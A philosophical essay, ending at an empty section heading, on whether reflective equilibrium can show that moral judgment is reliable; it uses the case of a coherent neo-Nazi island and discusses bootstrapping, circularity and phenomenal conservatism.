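# Can moral intuitions vindicate themselves? Circularity in reflective equilibrium and the reliability of moral judgment

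## What is reflective equilibrium, and what would it mean for moral judgment to be reliable?

Moral epistemology is the study of how people could know, or reasonably believe, that an act is right or wrong. A recurring problem in the field is how to check a moral judgment. Someone who doubts her estimate of a room's length can use a tape measure, but she has no comparably convenient way to check her belief that it is wrong to eat animals. She can ask whether the belief follows from a principle, perhaps that causing needless pain is wrong, but the principle is also a moral belief. She can consider a different case, about dogs or human infants, but then she is relying on her judgment about that case. She can learn what pigs feel, but that helps only if she already has a view about why feelings matter. People nearly always check one moral judgment against another, and if all their moral judgments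 were unreliable, it is hard to see how this procedure would reveal it.

The careful version of the procedure is called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has called it "the only defensible method".

A moral judgment is a belief that something is right, wrong, good or bad, however the person came to hold it. Someone has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to her without her inferring it from anything else. Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, compares intuitions to the way a twig in water can look bent to someone who does not believe it is. A person can likewise have an intuition and reject it. Killoren's example is the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who appears to admit to intuitions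 that contradict his own theory. A considered judgment is a moral judgment made in conditions that favour good judgment, or that people think favour it, such as calm, adequate information and no personal stake. It may result from a long chain of inference, and it can be about one case or a broad principle.

### From rules of logic to principles of justice

The idea has a close relative in logic. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what could justify a rule of inference, and answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. For example, a rule that lets us infer "all B are A" from "all A are B" would let us infer "all animals are dogs" from "all dogs are animals". Nobody will accept that inference, so we reject the rule. In other cases we keep the rule and reject the inference. A gambler who has seen five reds in a row may be tempted to infer that black is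 due, but if he is unwilling to give up the rule about independent events that this breaks, he rejects the inference. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) quotes Goodman's claim that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". Goodman conceded that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

John Rawls had proposed something similar for ethics four years earlier, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The first step in his procedure is to collect the considered judgments that competent people make about real conflicts of interest. The second is to find what he called an explication of those judgments, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them deliberately to the same verdicts, case by case, that the judges had reached without using the principles.

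A match of this kind gave Rawls one reason to accept the principles, and he added three further tests. Competent judges should come to accept the principles freely after open discussion. The principles should also settle cases that had perplexed those judges, to the satisfaction of nearly all of them. Finally, when a principle conflicts with a judgment, the judges should sometimes keep the principle and give up the judgment. For example, people often blame someone for a character trait that the person would have had regardless of their choices. Rawls observed that many of them withdraw the blame and keep the rule when confronted with the rule that nobody deserves condemnation for such traits. He thought it desirable, though not essential, to be able to explain the source of a discarded judgment, such as a mistake of fact or a narrow bias.

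Rawls named the method twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). There he tested principles of justice by imagining people in an "original position", who choose principles for their society without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. If the principles they would choose conflict with considered judgments, one can revise either the description of the original position or the judgments, and Rawls expected to go back and forth between the two. He treated a few convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as "provisional fixed points" that principles should match, though even these can be revised. The result is an equilibrium because principles and judgments coincide, and reflective because the person knows which principles her judgments conform to and what those principles rest on.

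Everything so far fits narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person looks for principles that match the judgments she already has and corrects a few irregularities. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares this to writing a grammar for someone's speech. A grammar of a dialect can be wrong only by misdescribing its speakers, so the comparison shows that the narrow version claims little beyond an accurate description of the person's judgments.

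Rawls wanted the wide version. Someone in wide equilibrium has also considered rival principles, ideally all the plausible ones, and the arguments for them. Her views may have changed radically in the process, which Rawls doubted anyone could ever complete. Norman Daniels gave wide equilibrium its now-standard form in his 1979 paper *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*. He thought that a moral theory made only of judgments and principles could not solve the problem of justification unless the judgments were given a privileged status. So he added a third set of beliefs, background theories about matters such as what a person is or what morality does in a society.

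Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate how a background theory can affect how plausible a principle seems. Rawls assumed that persons are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between persons are metaphysically shallow. If he was right, trading one person's loss against another's gain looks more like a single person accepting a dull afternoon for a better evening, and utilitarian principles become more attractive.

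Daniels added an independence constraint, under which a substantial share of the moral judgments that support the background theories should be different from the ones that support the principles. Otherwise the background theories only repeat the support that those judgments already gave the principles.

The term "reflective equilibrium" has several senses. A Harvard seminar handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), distinguishes a state that someone's beliefs can be in, a method for doing philosophy, and a theory of what justifies beliefs. Kauppinen and Hirvelä count 256 possible variants of the method. Rawls's own aims were partly psychological. In 1974 he wrote that one may "bracket the problem of moral truth" and study the moral conceptions people hold. Mikhail, in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, criticises Daniels's influential reading for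 leaving out the psychology. Most later writers have nonetheless followed Daniels and used the method to justify moral beliefs, which raises a question of reliability that a purely descriptive study of someone's moral outlook would not.

### A rule against lying

Suppose Agnes wants to work out when lying is wrong. She starts with four verdicts. A car dealer wronged a buyer by lying about the mileage. A colleague wronged the rest of the office by calling in sick and going to the beach. A doctor wronged a dying patient by telling him he would recover, to spare him grief. Her own lie last week that got her out of a dull dinner was fine.

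She had something to gain from the last verdict, so she sets it aside for now. The remaining three suggest the principle that it is always wrong to lie. This principle is simple, fits all three verdicts, and covers cases she has never thought about.

Then she considers one of those cases. A man with a knife comes to the door looking for her neighbour, who is hiding upstairs. She says that the neighbour has left town, the man goes away, and the neighbour lives. Agnes judges that she ought to tell this lie, but her principle forbids it, so one of the two has to change. The Harvard handout says she might choose arbitrarily, by what seems more plausible to her, or by what is in fact more plausible. She can attempt the third only by relying on how things seem to her. She is far surer of her judgment about the neighbour than of the word "always" in her principle, which she had adopted because none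 of her cases counted against it. She therefore revises the principle, whereas Immanuel Kant, facing the same conflict, kept it.

Her first repair is that lying is wrong unless the lie does more good than harm. That accounts for the man with the knife, but it may also excuse the doctor, whose patient died content, and she is confident that the doctor was wrong to lie. Her second repair is that lying is wrong except to someone who would use the truth to do a serious wrong. This fits her judgments about the dealer, the colleague, the doctor and the man with the knife.

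The principle also rules out the lie about the dinner, since her host would have done nothing wicked with the truth. Agnes therefore gives up her judgment that the lie was permissible. She was never very confident of it, and she can see that she made it because she wanted an evening at home. She has now used the principle to correct a judgment, as in the last of Rawls's tests, and her beliefs about lying are in narrow equilibrium.

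To widen the equilibrium, Agnes considers rival principles and asks why lying should be wrong at all. One theory is that a liar takes over a decision that belongs to somebody else. This supports her principle because the patient had his last months to plan, whereas the man with the knife has no claim on her help in deciding where to look. But if Agnes believes the theory only because it gives the right answer about the knife, it adds no support. If she also believes it because it explains what is wrong with drugging people or locking them in their rooms, her principle gains support from judgments she didn't use to frame it, as the independence constraint requires. Facts can matter too. If the doctor lied because he thought bad news kills patients, evidence about how patients fare after bad news bears on whether he did wrong.

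Agnes has reasoned well by most people's standards. Still, whenever two of her beliefs conflicted, she kept the one she was more confident in. Widening the equilibrium gave her more beliefs to consider, but she resolved conflicts between them in the same way.

### Reliability and warrant

The reliability of a person, or of a way of forming beliefs, is the truth ratio, which is the proportion of the resulting judgments on a given kind of question that are true. Someone who judges eighty cases about promises and gets sixty right has a truth ratio of 0.75 on promises, but may do much worse on the treatment of animals.

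Killoren sets a baseline by comparing two characters who both want to do the right thing. Jeb thinks through the facts and asks himself whether the act seems right. Matt flips a coin, heads for right and tails for wrong. A fair coin has an expected truth ratio of one half on yes-or-no questions, and Killoren asks whether there is good reason to think that Jeb does no better. Even if Jeb does slightly better, that may not be enough to justify believing his judgments. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time should bet on heads, but she is probably not justified in believing that the next toss will come up heads. Killoren also remarks that Matt could do no worse unless he aimed at acting wrongly. This seems mistaken, because a person with thoroughly bad values could sincerely aim at the right and still score below one half if his errors were systematic.

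Warrant, also called justification, is whatever entitles a person to hold a belief. A belief can be warranted even if its source is unreliable. For example, a nurse might use a thermometer that came from a good supplier with a calibration certificate. If it is faulty and most of its readings are wrong, but she has no reason to suspect this, it is still reasonable for her to believe the reading.

Philosophers dispute how far a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable source. Kauppinen and Hirvelä discuss a person who prefers one job candidate out of prejudice but does not believe he is prejudiced. His preference coheres perfectly with everything else he takes to be true. On one view of justification, he is blameless and so in a sense justified. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think this view is too lenient, since he might have noticed the prejudice had he been more conscientious. Philosophers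 who tie justification closely to truth will judge him more harshly still. But even if justification requires a reliable source, whether Agnes may hold her belief about lying is a different question from what share of her moral beliefs are true. She may well be entitled to her revised principle, but she has not measured that share. To measure it, she would need a list of correct answers, which would itself be a list of moral judgments.

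Killoren explicitly assumes that a person's intuition that something is wrong does not by itself make it wrong, so any given intuition could be mistaken. He finds this highly plausible, but he assumes it because otherwise intuition would automatically be more reliable than a coin flip, and there would be nothing to investigate. Given this assumption, the fact that a person's intuitions seem sensible to her is much weaker evidence that they are reliable. Killoren points out that her intuitions will seem plausible to her whatever psychological mechanism produces them, since a mechanism whose products did not seem plausible to her would not be the one producing her intuitions.

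### If moral truth depends on judgment

The question is most pressing for moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Realists can use reflective equilibrium, and several do, but they must accept that someone might apply it faultlessly and still reach false conclusions.

Constructivists take moral truth to depend on what survives reflection. In the version that Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe, torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. Beliefs held in equilibrium then cannot be mistaken. That leaves the smaller question of how many everyday moral judgments would survive reflection, and the answer could be rather few. If the constructivist means an ideal reflection that no actual person completes, much of the original question returns, because an actual equilibrium might be far from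 the ideal one. Kauppinen and Hirvelä report that the view is not popular as a defence of the method. Torture seems to be wrong regardless of what anyone believes about it, and if different people reach different equilibria, torture could be wrong for one of them and not for another.

Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims are true or false. On their view, someone who calls torture wrong expresses an attitude or issues a prescription. There are then no true judgments to count, so a truth ratio makes no sense, and neither does moral knowledge if knowledge requires true belief. Some non-cognitivists still want to talk about moral truth in the ordinary way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explains, an expressivist (someone who takes moral claims to express attitudes) can adopt a deflationary account of truth, on which calling a claim true does little more than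 affirm it again. She may then say that many of her moral beliefs are justified and true, without implying that they represent a moral reality. She may also worry that many of them are false, but this would itself be a moral worry about whether to keep her attitudes, and she could rely only on her other attitudes to settle it.

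## What does the neo-Nazi island show?

Agnes's views about lying were ordinary, so it was natural to assume that the method had served her well. Suppose instead that a band of neo-Nazis settled a remote island four generations ago, and nobody has arrived or left since. Their descendants believe that people of certain ancestries have no moral claims on anyone, and that killing them is permissible and sometimes a duty. Nobody of these ancestries lives on the island, so the islanders gain nothing from the belief. They are calm, patient and honest with one another. Over many years they have fitted their verdicts about cases to principles, and both to theories about what a person is and what a society is for, giving up some verdicts along the way. One islander used to feel that killing a child of one of these ancestries would be wrong. She looked for a principle to support the feeling, found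 none she could accept, and attributed it to squeamishness.

The islanders ask whether their moral judgment is reliable. They compare a hundred of their everyday moral verdicts with their principles and with what they think after long reflection, and find that 97 are correct. They conclude that they are very good at moral questions.

The case supports a short argument:

1. The islanders' moral judgments are in reflective equilibrium, so the islanders pass their own test of reliability.
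2. On questions about how to treat people of other ancestries, most of the islanders' judgments are false.
3. So a community can pass the test and still be unreliable on a large and important class of moral questions.
4. So the fact that a community passes does not by itself show that its moral judgment is reliable.

The second premise covers only one class of questions, since the islanders may be sound on theft and promises among themselves. It is also a moral premise, and an islander would reject it. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011), a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, defends judging others in this way. Its example is an alien species that we know only in the abstract. We would have no reason to expect such a species to be morally reliable, but if we looked at what its members judge and do, and they seemed sympathetic and altruistic, we could be fairly confident that they were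 on the right track. The islanders do badly by this standard, though an islander who applied the same procedure to us would conclude the same about us.

The argument works without the second premise, however. Suppose the people of another island think that everyone's life counts equally, and their views cohere just as well. If moral truth does not depend on what people think, then the two islands' truth ratios add up to one on the yes-or-no questions where they give opposite answers. So at least one island does no better on those questions than Killoren's coin, though both pass the test. Even an islander can accept this without deciding which island is wrong.

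The argument does not support the much stronger claim that our own moral judgment is unreliable too. A pupil who marks her exam with an answer key copied from her own answers will get full marks however little she knows. Her marks are no evidence of what she knows, but she may still be the best in the class. To show that we are unreliable, the argument would need a further premise, such as that most coherent moral codes are bad, or that our moral beliefs come from a process unconnected with the truth. The argument also does not show that we lack warrant for our moral beliefs, since the nurse in the earlier example was entitled to believe her thermometer without having tested it.

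### False facts and unfinished reflection

An obvious reply is that the islanders could not pass. Historical Nazis believed a lot of false biology and many false conspiracy theories. If the islanders' moral views depend on similar beliefs, better information would upset their equilibrium.

Williamson, in *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, discusses a related reply by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who thinks that any actual Nazi would hold beliefs that count against his Nazism. He probably believes that human life is precious and that people are not to blame for what they cannot control, and he probably admires some people who are not Aryans. Williamson finds this too optimistic. A Nazi may think that only Aryan life is precious. He may persuade himself that everyone he admires is really an Aryan. He may agree that nobody is to blame for their ancestry and still regard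 the killing as something like exterminating a virus, which does not involve blame.

Part of this answer leaves the factual objection unanswered. A Nazi who decides that his friend is an Aryan may be mistaken about the friend's grandparents, and someone could show him the records. But we can construct the case without any such mistake. An islander might know that people of every ancestry feel pain, love their children and write symphonies, and still hold as a basic principle, which no discovery in biology would refute, that ancestry determines whose pain counts.

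Smithies, in *The Problem of Morally Repugnant Beliefs*, reports an even simpler example from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, the principle that "one is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". Kelly and McGrath see nothing incoherent in the idea of someone who believes this confidently and stably while knowing all the non-moral facts and having no stake in the matter. Smithies also discusses a case from Gideon Rosen that is closer to history. An ancient Hittite lord buys and sells people and breaks up their families. He has simply absorbed the standards of his society, and does not think that slaves are innately inferior. If such lords existed, grave moral error does not always rest on a factual error.

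The islanders' equilibrium may be incomplete because they have never heard the case for equality from anyone who believes it, but hearing it would not necessarily change their views. They could read Kant, Mill and the abolitionists carefully and find that each argument has a premise that seems false to them, such as that a given pain matters equally whoever feels it. They would reject the premise because they are more confident in their own principle, which is how Agnes settled her conflicts.

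Perhaps the islanders would see their mistake if they considered every argument and reflected perfectly. But if our only reason for calling their reflection unfinished is that they still hold the wrong views, we are using "finished" to mean "correct", and nobody could tell that they had finished without already knowing the moral truth. Also, if only a complete equilibrium counts as a pass, then by Rawls's own account we have probably not passed either.

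The reply has some force, because an islander with no false non-moral beliefs is less like any actual neo-Nazi, and it may be rare for a community to be so wrong about morality while being right about everything else. The argument requires only that such a community be possible, but how rare such communities are affects how much evidence a pass provides.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that a moral code has a 0.5 probability of being reliable before anyone tests it, and that reliable and unreliable codes each pass the test of coherence 95 per cent of the time. Out of 200 codes, 100 of each kind, 190 will pass, and 95 of those will be reliable. Learning that a code has passed therefore leaves the probability that it is reliable at 0.5.

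Now suppose that unreliable codes pass only 60 per cent of the time. Then 155 codes pass, of which 95 are reliable, and the probability rises:

P(reliable | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61

Coherence is evidence of reliability only to the extent that unreliable codes tend to fail the coherence test. For a pass to raise the probability that a code is reliable from 0.5 to 0.9, about nine in ten unreliable codes would have to fail. If 60 per cent of unreliable codes pass, failing is stronger evidence than passing. Only 5 reliable codes fail, against 40 unreliable ones, so the probability that a failing code is reliable is about 0.11.

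These figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate. Bad codes might fail fairly often if they usually rely on false beliefs about the world, or if they contain exceptions that their adherents cannot defend in general terms. But reflective equilibrium allows people to revise their views until they fit together, as Agnes did. A persistent community can do the same from almost any starting point, which suggests that the pass rate for bad codes is high among those who finish. Knowing how much a community had to change along the way would be more informative, although a community that starts out uniformly bigoted may have to change very little.

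The philosopher Michael Huemer, who defends trust in moral intuition, has a higher opinion of such checks. In *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer (2005) points out that someone who thinks abortion is wrong can ask whether it seems wrong to other people. She can also compare her intuition with her view of a similar case, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a person who wakes up connected to a sick violinist who will die if disconnected. Huemer says many intuitions fail tests like these, and he is surely right, so the tests are worth running. But an islander who asks her neighbours whether it is permissible to kill outsiders will hear that it is. They had the same teachers as she did and would agree with her whether or not the belief was true, so their agreement should hardly make her more confident.

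The pass rates are also hard to estimate. Someone would have to sort past moral codes into reliable and unreliable ones and count how many of each cohered, and an islander would sort them very differently from an abolitionist. Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, warns that measuring the reliability of a process that produces moral beliefs would be circular if it assumed which of those beliefs were true. Epistemologists call one such procedure "bootstrapping", in which a person counts a source's own outputs as evidence that the source is accurate.

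### Inputs without credibility

Critics of Rawls had raised a related worry long before. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that if the judgments that go into reflective equilibrium have no credibility to begin with, fitting them together does not produce justified beliefs. Cloos (2009) discusses Brandt's version in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments* and calls the worry the input objection.

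Suppose ten witnesses who have not spoken to each other all report a red car leaving the scene of a robbery. If each is even slightly more likely to report a red car when there was one than when there was not, their agreement is much stronger evidence than a single report. But if each is equally likely to report a red car either way, their agreement is no evidence at all. Cloos cites technical results in formal epistemology for a similar conclusion, that coherence alone does not make beliefs more likely to be true.

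Daniels responded to Brandt by developing wide equilibrium, but conceded that it would be good to have "a philosophically satisfactory set of credentials" for the reliability of considered judgments. Cloos thinks that this and most other responses evade the objection. He proposes treating considered judgments as fallible foundations and adding three filters to separate good judgments from bad ones, with slavery as his case study. The islanders would be a hard test for any such filter because their judgments already count as considered judgments. A filter that excluded every judgment giving weight to ancestry would exclude theirs, but choosing that filter requires a moral judgment that they do not share.

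Kelly and McGrath turn the objection into a dilemma, which Smithies summarises as "garbage in, garbage out". If the inputs need justification from a source other than coherence, then coherence is not enough to justify moral beliefs. If they don't, someone could be justified in believing that she must occasionally kill at random. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who defends a coherence theory of moral justification, accepts that a person can be justified in holding moral beliefs that the rest of us find both false and repugnant.

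Answering Brandt's objection, which concerns warrant, would not answer the island argument, which concerns reliability. If everyone's considered judgments start with some credibility simply because they seem true, then the islanders' judgments do too, even though they are false.

### Phenomenal conservatism and its villains

Huemer holds something close to that supposition, which he calls phenomenal conservatism. On this principle, if something seems true to a person, that gives her at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater. A defeater is evidence against the belief or evidence that the seeming is unreliable. Stronger seemings give more justification. When two seemings conflict, Huemer advises keeping the more obvious one and looking for the coherent set of beliefs that stays closest to how things seem. He describes this as the method of reflective equilibrium.

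His main argument for the principle is that rejecting it is self-defeating. Anyone who rejects it presumably does so because it seems false to her, or seems to conflict with other things that seem true, so she relies on seemings herself. He also thinks that if moral intuitions needed independent support before anyone could trust them, perception, memory and reasoning would need it too. Nobody could provide that support without using one of these faculties, so we would have to give up all our beliefs.

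*Defeating Phenomenal Conservatism* (Littlejohn 2011) tests the principle on a group of terrorists and a cannibal. It seems to the terrorists that there is a God, that people are God's property, and that God commands the killing of innocents. The cannibal is hungry, and it does not seem to her that a stranger's life gives her any reason not to kill. Littlejohn isolates his characters to remove defeaters. The cannibal's victims struggle, but they don't speak her language, so she never hears their arguments about the dignity of persons. If seemings without defeaters justify beliefs, then the terrorists are justified in believing that they ought to kill, and the cannibal is justified in believing that she does no wrong.

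Littlejohn then adds the JJ principle, that someone who justifiably judges that she should do something is justified in doing it. Together, the two principles imply that the killings are justified. Huemer could avoid this conclusion by denying JJ, but Littlejohn thinks this would be awkward. He imagines a pilot, Tom, who bombed a munitions factory and also destroyed a hospital. Two advisers tell Tom that he was right to believe he should drop the bombs, but that he should not have dropped them. Tom is baffled, and Littlejohn sympathises. Littlejohn admits that this is not a compelling case for JJ, but he argues that the intuitions Huemer uses to support the idea that justification depends only on how things seem would support JJ equally well. Huemer therefore has to accept the conclusion about terrorists or give up his argument for his own principle.

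Huemer's chapter predates this criticism but contains the beginnings of a reply. He considers the complaint that, on his view, someone with the intuition that eating meat is not wrong would be justified in believing it. He grants this but sees no problem, since someone who looked up and had a visual experience of a red sky would also have some justification for believing that the sky was red. So Huemer could accept that the islanders' beliefs have some justification, and add that it can be defeated. He also says that intuitions are less credible when few people share them or when they are open to bias. That would give the islanders reason for doubt if they knew that most people disagreed with them, but they have never met anyone from outside the island.

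### Boghossian and Williamson on the consistent neo-Nazi

Williamson imagines a neo-Nazi to whom it seems that he ought to kill innocent members of certain groups. His unconscious biases have made all his other seemings and beliefs agree with this one. Williamson uses this example to argue against internalism about justification, the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is inside the believer's mind, such as how things seem to him. Boghossian holds a version of this view, on which intuitions justify moral beliefs.

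Boghossian doubts that a consistent Nazi is possible, but he also has a reply in case one is. He compares the Nazi to a brain in a vat, whose experiences are just like those of a person with a body. Internalists usually say that the brain is fully justified in believing that it has hands, although it has none. Boghossian accepts that the Nazi's belief would likewise be justified but false. He then tries to show that this would not make the killings justified. If the right act is whichever one has the best consequences, a person might have excellent evidence that an act meets that standard and still be wrong. Her belief that she should do it would be justified, but the act would not be. Boghossian suggests that reasons for belief depend on a person's perspective in a way that reasons for action need not.

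Williamson replies that Boghossian judges the belief and the act by different standards, and he sees no reason to do so. If we judge both by the agent's evidence, then someone whose evidence supports believing that she should act is justified in acting. If we judge both by the facts, neither the false belief nor the act is justified. He also suspects that internalism allows "prejudice-laundering", in which an unconscious prejudice produces an intuition that then justifies a belief with the same content.

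Williamson argues more convincingly than Boghossian about the link between belief and action, though he says his arguments for it are not conclusive. Smithies adds that if the Nazi should believe that he ought to kill, yet should not kill, then he should act against his own judgment, which is a standard example of irrationality. But Boghossian and Williamson's agreement that the Nazi's belief is false matters more for the island. If Boghossian is right, the islanders are still unreliable even though they are both justified and coherent.

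Williamson is an externalist, so he thinks justification can depend on facts outside the believer's mind. On his view, someone who judges that it is wrong to hurt a person for fun typically knows that it is, and does not need to inspect her intuitions first. The neo-Nazi may feel just as sure that he ought to kill, but he cannot know this because it is false. Williamson holds that only knowledge fully justifies a belief, so we can have a justification that the islanders lack even though both communities feel equally certain. Littlejohn does not fully accept the equation of justification with knowledge, but uses it to show that an externalist can also resist Huemer's charge of self-defeat. She can agree that all her beliefs rest on how things seem to her, and still hold that facts she is unaware of may defeat the justification these seemings provide.

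Smithies thinks that the externalists go too far. A doctor with misleading evidence may justifiably believe that a medicine will cure her patient when it will kill him, and she does nothing wrong in prescribing it. Smithies wants to treat the Nazi differently. He proposes that everyone has sufficient justification, independent of experience, to believe certain necessary moral truths, such as that genocide is always wrong. An islander is therefore never justified in believing otherwise, whatever her upbringing. She may have an excuse, and Smithies allows that she may even be psychologically unable to know the truth that she has justification to believe.

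The island argument does not rule out that, on either view, we have warrant and the islanders have none. But an islander could adopt the same theory of warrant and say that she knows, while sentiment has misled outsiders. An externalist can reply that people often know things they cannot prove to a sceptic. Someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if she has never checked her eyesight. That is a good answer to the claim that we have no moral knowledge. It does not help anyone establish that her own community has the knowledge and the island does not, because she will have to use moral judgments to do it.

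## When is it circular to support moral judgments with moral judgments, and does the circle matter?

An islander who defends her moral views with other moral views seems to argue in a circle, and so does an outsider who uses moral views to criticise her. But people call several things circular, and not all of them are faults.

The plainest case of circularity is an argument whose conclusion is among its premises. If Agnes argues that the doctor wronged his patient because it was wrong of him to lie to the patient, she has given no reason for her conclusion. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls this logical circularity. Such an argument is valid, but anyone entitled to the premise was already entitled to the conclusion.

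Alston is more interested in what he calls epistemic circularity, in which someone supports the reliability of a source of belief with premises she has only by trusting that source. Suppose one person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and another looks and sees that there is. They check a large sample of beliefs this way, find 97 per cent are true, and conclude that sense perception is reliable. The conclusion isn't among the premises, which are about goldfinches, trees and what people believed about them. But the checker had to look to tell whether the beliefs were true. If someone kept asking why she accepted her premises, she would eventually have to say that her senses are reliable. And the argument could not persuade anyone who really doubted that, because he would doubt the premises too.

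Mutual support is different again, because no belief supports itself and Agnes draws no conclusion about how reliable she is. Her judgment about drugging people supports her theory of why lying is wrong, and the theory supports her principle about lying. She would go wrong only if she then used the principle to become surer of the theory, and the theory to become surer still of the principle, as though she had learned something new each time.

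Reflective equilibrium consists mostly of mutual support of this kind. The support becomes logically circular if someone counts the same judgment twice, which Daniels's independence constraint is meant to prevent. Epistemic circularity can enter at the start, when a person decides which of her judgments to set aside as distorted. Some experiments suggest that people judge a harm differently when someone causes it from a distance. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that anyone who calls this a distortion is relying on the moral belief that distance is irrelevant. Epistemic circularity can also enter at the end, if the person infers from her equilibrium that her moral judgment is reliable, as the islanders did and Agnes did not.

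### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose Agnes now wants to know how reliable she is. She writes down 20 yes-or-no moral questions and answers them. The first is whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for damage that was there before the tenant moved in, and she answers that he may not. Then she marks her answers. For each question, she asks herself what the right answer is and compares it with what she wrote. She reasons about the first question as follows:

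1. I judged that the landlord may not keep the deposit.
2. The landlord may not keep the deposit.
3. So my judgment on this question was correct.

She does the same for the other 19 questions, scores 20 out of 20, and infers that her moral judgment is reliable.

Jonathan Vogel introduced a case like this in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, though she has never checked it. Each time she sees it read "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After enough readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a version with coloured cards. Someone holds up a card that looks red to Cohen. He concludes that it is red, and therefore that his colour vision worked. After more cards, he infers that his colour vision is reliable.

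It is hard to say which step is at fault. Agnes knows what she judged. If she is entitled to her belief about the landlord, she is entitled to line 2, and line 3 follows. A sample of 20 is small, but a bigger one wouldn't help. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows that the problem can arise without generalising from a sample. If Agnes somehow knew that her moral judgment was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" that it was always right from the question about the landlord alone.

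Cohen objects that the person taking such a test knows beforehand that each answer will be marked correct, so the test cannot confirm anything. He adds that the test would miss a systematic fault. If red things always looked green to him, he would call each red card green, check it by looking again, and pass. An islander who marked her own answers about outsiders would also score 20 out of 20.

Titelbaum generalises this diagnosis. On his view, an investigation that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

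- The person is not justified in believing the claim when she starts.
- She knows that the investigation will not justify her in denying the claim.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will finish up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The jester is a ladies' man and everything he says is true, but the king learns nothing, because he would have heard similar stories either way. Titelbaum concludes that a correct theory of justification should not allow no-lose investigations, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. Agnes's test would be a no-lose investigation if the theory let her become justified in thinking herself reliable merely because she was. In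 terms of the earlier probability calculation, reliable and unreliable people would pass equally often.

Agnes could improve the test by answering the same questions again a year later without looking at her first answers. Suppose she gives the same answer to 17 and the opposite answer to 3. Each time she changed her mind, one of her two answers was false, so at least 3 of her 40 answers were false and her truth ratio was at most 37/40. But it could be as low as 3/40, because all the answers she repeated could be false.

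Reflective equilibrium is more like the improved test. The islanders compared a hundred verdicts with their principles and found 3 mistakes, so they could have found more. Cohen concedes something similar about his cards. If their colours had seemed to keep changing, he would have had reason to doubt his eyes, so the fact that they didn't is some evidence that his colour vision is reliable. He thinks this evidence is much too weak, because it does nothing to rule out systematic error. The islanders' score is also some evidence of reliability, but it is much too weak for the same reason.

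### Scarfone's argument

Scarfone (2018), in *The Trouble About Moral Facts*, finds a circle inside reflective equilibrium itself, before anyone draws a conclusion about reliability. He is a moral sceptic, and his target is a suggestion by the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch thinks that if our moral beliefs start out not too far from the truth, we can get closer to it by removing inconsistencies and arbitrary distinctions. Scarfone takes this to be reflective equilibrium in all but name, and argues roughly as follows:

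1. According to reflective equilibrium, a moral judgment is justified if it agrees with a general principle that accounts for it.
2. That a certain principle accounts for a certain judgment is itself a judgment.
3. Reflective equilibrium is a general theory of justification, which applies to logic and philosophical method as well as to ethics, so this further judgment also needs justification by reflective equilibrium.
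4. So the further judgment must agree with a principle that accounts for it, which is yet another judgment.
5. So we can conclude that the original moral judgment is justified only if we already accept that reflective equilibrium justifies judgments.

He calls this "flagrantly circular" and also describes it as a regress, in which each justification itself needs to be justified.

For example, Agnes thinks that her revised principle accounts for her verdict on the car dealer. T. M. Scanlon, whose version of the method Scarfone discusses at length, takes this to mean, much as Rawls did, that someone simply applying the principle would reach the same verdict. Agnes has to judge that this is true in the dealer's case. If she needs a principle to support that judgment, she might use Scanlon's definition, but then she would have to judge that the definition covers her case, and that judgment would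 need support in turn.

The third premise is the easiest to reject. Whether a principle implies a verdict is a question of logic, and an islander and an abolitionist could agree on what each other's principles imply. Someone who uses reflective equilibrium only in ethics can say that Agnes is justified in linking her principle to her verdict because she can follow an inference, but would have to give up Goodman's claim that the method also justifies logic. Scarfone counts the method's generality as one of its virtues, but this seems a small loss.

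Even someone who accepts the third premise can resist the conclusion. The first four steps concern what makes a judgment justified, while the fifth concerns what we must accept to conclude that it is. Agnes's belief could be justified by its place in her equilibrium even if she had never heard of reflective equilibrium. Alston gives a similar answer to philosophers who say that a sensory experience cannot justify a belief unless the person is also justified in believing that such experiences are reliable. He says that, by the same reasoning, the experience and that extra belief would not be enough together either, because the person would need a further belief that the combination is reliable. At some point a condition must be enough just by holding, whether or not the person has a justified belief about it, and Alston sees no reason why the experience itself should not be that condition.

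Scarfone has a better objection, which does not depend on the circle. He asks why agreement between our judgments and our principles should bring us closer to the moral facts, and he finds no answer in Goodman or Rawls.

### The coherentist defence

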